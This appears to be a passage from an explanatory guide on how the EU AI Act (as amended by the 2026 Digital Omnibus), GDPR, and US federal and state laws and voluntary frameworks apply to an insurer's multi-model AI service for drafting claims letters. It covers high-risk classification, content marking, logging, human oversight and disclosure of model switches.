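The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its duties begin in stages. In July 2026 the EU changed the timetable with a second regulation, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Lawmakers explained that both the technical standards that companies need and the national bodies that check compliance were late. The amendments took effect three days after their publication on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

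The transparency duties in Article 50 of the EU AI Act kept their original date of 2 August 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the duties for high-risk systems were postponed. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts and toys. An Annex III system that is on the market before 2 December 2027 stays exempt until its design changes significantly. Replacing the main drafting model in a pipeline could well count as such a change, so an operator shouldn't rely on this exemption for long.

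The Act assigns most duties to one of two roles. A *provider* develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. A *deployer* uses an AI system in its work. The insurer built the letter service and also uses it, so it has both roles. Its handlers are not separate deployers, because they work under its instructions. If the insurer licenses the service to a smaller insurer, the smaller one is a deployer and the original insurer is its provider. (The Act also uses "operator" as a collective term that includes importers and distributors.) The developer of a general-purpose model has duties of its own. A host that only runs somebody else's model has no separate role and is covered mainly as a supplier.

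The duty in Article 4 applies to nearly everyone. It used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but since July they have only had to take measures to support that understanding. The insurer must therefore offer its handlers some training, but no longer has to guarantee the result.

### Is the letter service high-risk?

Annex III has one entry for private insurance, which covers AI that assesses risks or sets prices for individuals in life and health insurance. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) exclude home and car insurance from this entry. They also exclude AI that manages health insurance claims by checking whether a claim is valid or working out the payment. The letter about the flooded kitchen is about a home insurance claim, so neither the type of insurance nor the task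 makes it high-risk.

These guidelines are a draft, and even the final version won't bind the courts. The Commission planned to adopt it by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance software company. A change to the passage on claims would matter to health insurers, but the Act itself sets the limit to life and health insurance.

The high-risk legal category does not reliably identify which outputs need careful review. Under the draft, AI that sets the premium for a health policy is high-risk, but AI that helps an insurer refuse to pay for an operation under the same policy is not. An operator that reviewed only outputs classified as high-risk under the Act would miss many that can seriously affect somebody's health or money.

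The letter service could still become high-risk if the insurer used it differently, for example to assess applicants for health insurance and draft letters that set out their exclusions. Writing mostly about kitchens would not exempt the service, because a system can qualify as high-risk even if risk assessment is only one of its purposes.

The system could also be high-risk because of how it treats the insurer's own staff. Annex III covers AI that monitors or evaluates workers, or assigns them tasks based on their individual behaviour. The European Commission gives the example of a law firm whose system distributes cases according to lawyers' billing hours, speed and responsiveness to email. A router that sent difficult claims to the handlers with the best records would be similar. But a system that warns only the worker about a possible mistake is not high-risk, provided it isn't designed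 to push people to work faster. The checking model can therefore flag a wrong clause to the handler. If the insurer turned those flags into a quality score for the handler's manager, the system would probably be high-risk.

A use listed in Annex III can fall outside the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, for instance because the AI only improves work that a person has already completed. In the draft's example, an AI tool polishes the wording of promotion reports that managers have finished. A life insurer whose staff assess an applicant before AI words the letter might make the same argument. The insurer would have to document its reasoning before using the system, and would also have to register the system. Systems that profile people never qualify for the exemption.

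### What Article 50 requires today

Article 50 applies whether or not a system is high-risk. Its first paragraph covers systems that interact directly with people, such as chatbots. The provider must design them so that people learn they are dealing with AI by the time the interaction starts. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) exclude messages that a person prepares with AI, properly reviews and then sends. The policyholder with the flooded kitchen therefore needs no AI notice under this paragraph. Neither do the handlers, because trained staff obviously know that they are using an internal AI tool.

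The disclosure requirements would change if the insurer let a chatbot discuss claims with policyholders. One clear notice at the start is enough for most chatbots, but the European Commission expects reminders where people are more likely to be misled, and its examples include insurance and complaints handling. A sentence in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is "this system uses LLMs" (large language models), because it describes the technology without explaining what it means for the user. A "powered by" line with the model's name seems to have the same defect, so naming the model is neither necessary nor sufficient.

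The insurer could more easily overlook Article 50(2). It requires a provider whose system generates text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated, and to make a means of detection available. Review by a handler doesn't remove this duty. Some technical and internal business documents are exempt, but only if they stay inside the company, and claims letters are sent outside it. Correcting spelling and grammar is also exempt, but drafting a whole letter from a handler's notes goes well beyond that. On the Commission's reading, the letters therefore probably need a mark. Systems in use before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply, so the duty now applies to the letter service whatever its age.

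A pipeline with several models makes marking harder. The draft that passes from the drafting model to the checking model needs no mark, because nobody is meant to read it at that stage, but the finished letter does. A provider may rely on a mark that a supplier's model adds, but remains responsible for showing that the mark works. If the large model's developer builds in a watermark, a hidden pattern in the choice of words, and the fallback model's developer doesn't, the 200 fallback letters would go out unmarked every month. The checking model's corrections could also damage an existing watermark.

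The insurer would do better to add a mark at the end of the pipeline, for example in the PDF's metadata. That may not be enough, because the Commission accepts such easily removed marks alone only in narrow cases, and printing the letter removes them. The Act requires marking to be effective and robust only as far as technically feasible, so what it requires for a short printed letter is debatable. The insurer should record which methods it considered and why it chose the one it used.

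The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* helps companies meet the EU AI Act's transparency requirements. Independent experts drafted it, and signing is voluntary. One section covers marking and detection, and the other covers labels for deepfakes and certain published texts. The code adds no legal duties. Companies that don't sign have to show by other means that they comply with the Act, and the Commission expects them to compare their own measures with the code's.

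Article 50(4) requires deployers to label deepfakes. They must also label AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. A private letter about a claim is not such a publication, but the European Commission's account of what counts as review is useful to any operator. The reviewer must know the subject and at least check the facts. Purely formal checks don't count, so the search for broken links and page numbers in Deloitte's Australian report would not have qualified. If AI changes the substance after a person has signed off, the exemption is lost. By the same logic, the insurer's checking model should run before the handler approves the letter and never afterwards.

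Breaking Article 50 can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is the lower of the two.

### What changes if a system is high-risk?

If the insurer extended the service to assess applicants for health insurance, it would have to meet a much longer list of duties from December 2027. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out these duties in their amended wording.

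Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically throughout its life. The records must help people spot risks and substantial changes, and monitor how the system works. The Act sets out a minimum list of log entries only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. That list includes the time of each use and the people who verified the result. An insurer has no such list to follow, and Article 12 doesn't mention the name of the model that answered. But an insurer would struggle to show that it could trace how the system worked if its log didn't show whether the fallback or the large model had answered.

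Under Articles 19 and 26, providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law says otherwise. Banks and insurers keep them with the records that financial services law already requires. Six months would have covered the kitchen complaint, which arrived after six weeks, but a policyholder who discovered the hidden exception a year later would have no guarantee that the logs still existed.

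Article 13 gives deployers a right to instructions for use, which must describe the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and any foreseeable circumstances that could reduce that accuracy. Switching to a fallback that cites the wrong clause more than three times as often as the large model is surely such a circumstance. The smaller insurer that licenses the service should therefore find the fallback's error rate in the instructions, although the Act doesn't mention fallbacks by name. Article 15 suggests backup plans as a way to make a system robust, so the Act allows fallbacks in principle.

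Article 14, on human oversight, requires the provider to build the system so that reviewers can understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These conditions are sensible, but the Act doesn't set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. An insurer could satisfy much of the wording by training its reviewers and giving them an override button, even if they still miss most wrong letters.

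Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, a deployer that uses an Annex III system to make or support decisions about people must tell them so. Article 86 entitles them to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions that seriously affect them. For life and health insurance, the deployer must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use, but none of these provisions requires it to name the model.

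Article 25 can turn a company that combines other companies' products from a deployer into a provider. It does so if the company puts its own name on a high-risk system, modifies one substantially, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. If the smaller insurer used the licensed letter service to assess health risks, it would take on all the provider's duties for that use. The original provider would have to hand over documentation, disclose known failures and give technical access for testing. It can avoid these duties by stating clearly beforehand that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, and many suppliers will presumably do this.

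A substantial modification is a change that the provider didn't plan for in its original assessment and that affects compliance or changes the assessed purpose. An operator can reduce legal uncertainty by listing its expected fallbacks and model updates in that assessment, but it would still have to test them.

Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its models, tools and services. The agreement must specify the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, except those that supply general-purpose models. This requirement would help the insurer get its host to declare settings and allow audits. It does not cover home insurance letters, so for those the insurer depends on its bargaining power.

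### What developers owe operators

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build the models into their own systems, however those companies use them. This duty took effect on 2 August 2025, but developers of models already on the market before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The documentation covers the model's abilities and limits, its licence, its release date, the maximum size of its inputs and outputs, and the type and origin of its training data. From the maximum input size alone, an insurer could learn that its fallback model can't read a whole claim file.

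Operators will probably still lack some information. Article 53 covers the model, not how a host runs it, so the documentation need not include the host's default temperature or mention a switch to lower numerical precision. Developers of free and open-source models don't have to give operators this documentation unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Tarn Labs might therefore not have to give the insurer any documentation, even though its model drafts 80% of the letters.

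A company that trains an existing model further can become a model provider itself. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines suggest that this happens when the further training uses more than a third of the original's training compute. The insurer's training on 40,000 letters is far below that threshold. Cursor's training of Composer 2 probably exceeded it, since by Lee Robinson's figure Cursor used about three times as much compute as Moonshot. If so, Cursor would have to document its own changes for companies in the EU that build Composer 2 into their systems, but Article 53 would not require it to name Kimi K2.5 to the programmers who use its editor.

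### The missing duty to name the model

No provision of the AI Act described above requires anyone to tell an ordinary user which model answered. Chatbot users must be told that they are dealing with AI, and AI-generated text must be recognisable by software. Providers don't have to keep what the European Commission calls "a full provenance chain", and the information required by Articles 13 and 53 goes to companies. A product could switch from a strong model to a weak one in the middle of a conversation and still comply with Article 50, provided the user knew that both were AI.

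Older laws cover part of this gap. EU consumer law forbids traders to mislead people about the main characteristics of a service, which the Commission notes can include AI functionality. The Commission doesn't discuss particular models, but a company that advertises a named model to sell a subscription, then serves a weaker one without telling customers, would be taking a serious legal risk. A product that never mentions a model avoids this risk, because the risk comes from the advertisement.

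Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask a company who has received their personal data, which may include the host. In a 2023 case about the Austrian postal service, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that they are generally entitled to the recipients' actual identities. The policyholder with the flooded kitchen could learn that the claim file went to Northway Cloud, but not necessarily that Beck 2 wrote the letter. A contract that keeps the host's name from handlers wouldn't justify withholding it from the policyholder.

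A model's name would help few policyholders. A more useful rule would require telling the people who rely on the output about any material switch of model, and keeping a record of which model was used for anyone who later investigates a complaint. The Act's rules for high-risk systems come closest to this, but they don't cover the kitchen letter.

### What applies in the United States?

The main federal rule for operators is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act, which bans unfair and deceptive business practices. A claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. In 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, tests showed the detector was only 53% accurate on general text. An operator could face the same kind of complaint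 if it describes answers as "verified" because two related models agreed, or if it bills for a named model and serves another. But Section 5 imposes no general duty to disclose every model switch.

In September 2025 the FTC also ordered seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Google's parent company Alphabet, to supply information about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how they test for harm to children and teenagers, and what they disclose to users and parents. Such orders don't create rules, so operators can't infer from them what they must disclose.

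If the insurer were American, it would answer mainly to state regulators, because federal law leaves most insurance regulation to the states. Many states have adopted a December 2023 model bulletin from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners. Under the bulletin, insurers should have a written programme for managing their AI, including systems they buy from others.

California comes closest to requiring the name of a system. Its AI Transparency Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, covers generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. The companies that provide them must put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio that gives the company's name, the system's name and version, and the time of creation. The Act doesn't cover text, and the product's name may differ from that of the model inside it. Since January 2026, a separate California law has required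 developers of public generative AI systems to publish a summary of their training data. It also applies to companies that substantially modify an existing system, for instance by fine-tuning it, but the summary needn't name the base model.

Utah's 2024 AI law, which lawmakers narrowed in 2025, requires a business to disclose that a consumer is dealing with generative AI if the consumer clearly asks. Members of licensed professions, such as doctors, must disclose it without being asked in high-risk exchanges, for example when the AI gives personal medical advice. A business also can't defend itself against a consumer protection claim by blaming the AI for a false statement. This last rule may matter most for a multi-model product, because the operator can't escape responsibility by blaming the fallback model.

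In May 2026 Colorado replaced its broad 2024 law on high-risk AI, which it had postponed, with a narrower one that applies from 1 January 2027. The new law covers automated systems that materially influence important decisions, including those about insurance. Companies will have to give notice that they use such a system. After an unfavourable decision, they must explain it and offer a way to correct wrong data and get a human review. In the letter service, a handler decides the claim before the models run, so the insurer would have a good argument that the law doesn't apply. That argument would fail if the service began to recommend decisions.

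### Voluntary frameworks

Operators that want more guidance than the law gives can turn to two widely used frameworks. One is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. It divides risk management into four functions: *govern* (policies and responsibilities), *map* (the system's context and possible harms), *measure* (testing) and *manage* (responding to the risks found).

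In its framework, NIST advises companies to keep an inventory of their AI systems, map the risks of every component, including those from third parties, and monitor pre-trained models as part of regular maintenance. It also recommends planning for failures in high-risk third-party systems. For the letter service, that plan would include the fallback and the rules for holding a letter. The framework sets no performance thresholds, so two companies can both follow it and accept very different error rates.

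ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, describes a management system for AI, meaning the policies, responsibilities and regular reviews through which a company controls its use of it. Under the standard, companies assess how their AI affects people, audit themselves and correct the problems they find. An annex lists controls, including event logs, information for users, incident reports, and a clear division of responsibility between the company, its suppliers and its customers. A company can leave out a control if it justifies the omission.

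Unlike NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 is designed for certification by an outside auditor. A certificate shows that the company has a working management system, but not that its products' answers are accurate. A business customer should ask which products the certificate covers and also request their error rates. The certificate doesn't prove compliance with the AI Act, because only standards that the EU has formally recognised for that purpose create a legal presumption of conformity.

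Both frameworks are voluntary unless a contract or a law adopts them. A large customer could make ISO certification a contractual requirement for the insurer before licensing the letter service. Texas's AI statute, in force since January 2026, gives companies a defence in some cases if they found the violation themselves and substantially follow NIST's guidance on generative AI.

### The duties and their dates

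The AI Act mainly requires the insurer to mark its home insurance letters and help its handlers understand AI. The duties in the high-risk rows would apply only if the insurer changed the service's purpose.

| Duty | Source | Date | Party bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support staff's understanding of AI | AI Act, Article 4 | February 2025; relaxed in July 2026 | Providers and deployers |
| Tell people they are dealing with AI | AI Act, Article 50(1) | 2 August 2026 | Providers of interactive systems |
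| Mark AI-generated content and make it detectable | AI Act, Article 50(2) | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for older systems | Providers of generative systems |
| Label deepfakes and certain published texts | AI Act, Article 50(4) | 2 August 2026 | Deployers |
| Document a general-purpose model for companies that build on it | AI Act, Article 53 | 2 August 2025; 2 August 2027 for older models | Model developers, with an open-source exemption |
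| Build in logging and human oversight, and supply instructions | AI Act, Articles 12–14 | 2 December 2027; 2 August 2028 for regulated products | Providers of high-risk systems |
| Keep logs for at least six months | AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | Same dates | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems |
| Agree in writing what information and access suppliers will give | AI Act, Article 25 | Same dates | Providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers |
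| Assign competent reviewers | AI Act, Article 26 | Same dates | Deployers of high-risk systems |
| Tell people that a high-risk system helps decide about them | AI Act, Article 26 | 2 December 2027 | Deployers of Annex III systems |
| Identify recipients of personal data on request | GDPR, Article 15 | May 2018 | Companies that control the data |
| Avoid unfair and deceptive practices | FTC Act, Section 5 | In force | Most US businesses, with limits for insurance |
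| Put the system's name and version in images, video and audio | California AI Transparency Act | 2 August 2026 | Companies behind large generative AI systems |
| Disclose the use of generative AI when a consumer asks | Utah's AI law | May 2024; narrowed in May 2025 | Businesses that deal with consumers |
| Give notice, explanations and human review | Colorado's law on automated decisions | 1 January 2027 | Companies that use such systems for important decisions |
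| Manage AI risks systematically | NIST framework; ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary | Companies that adopt them or accept them by contract |
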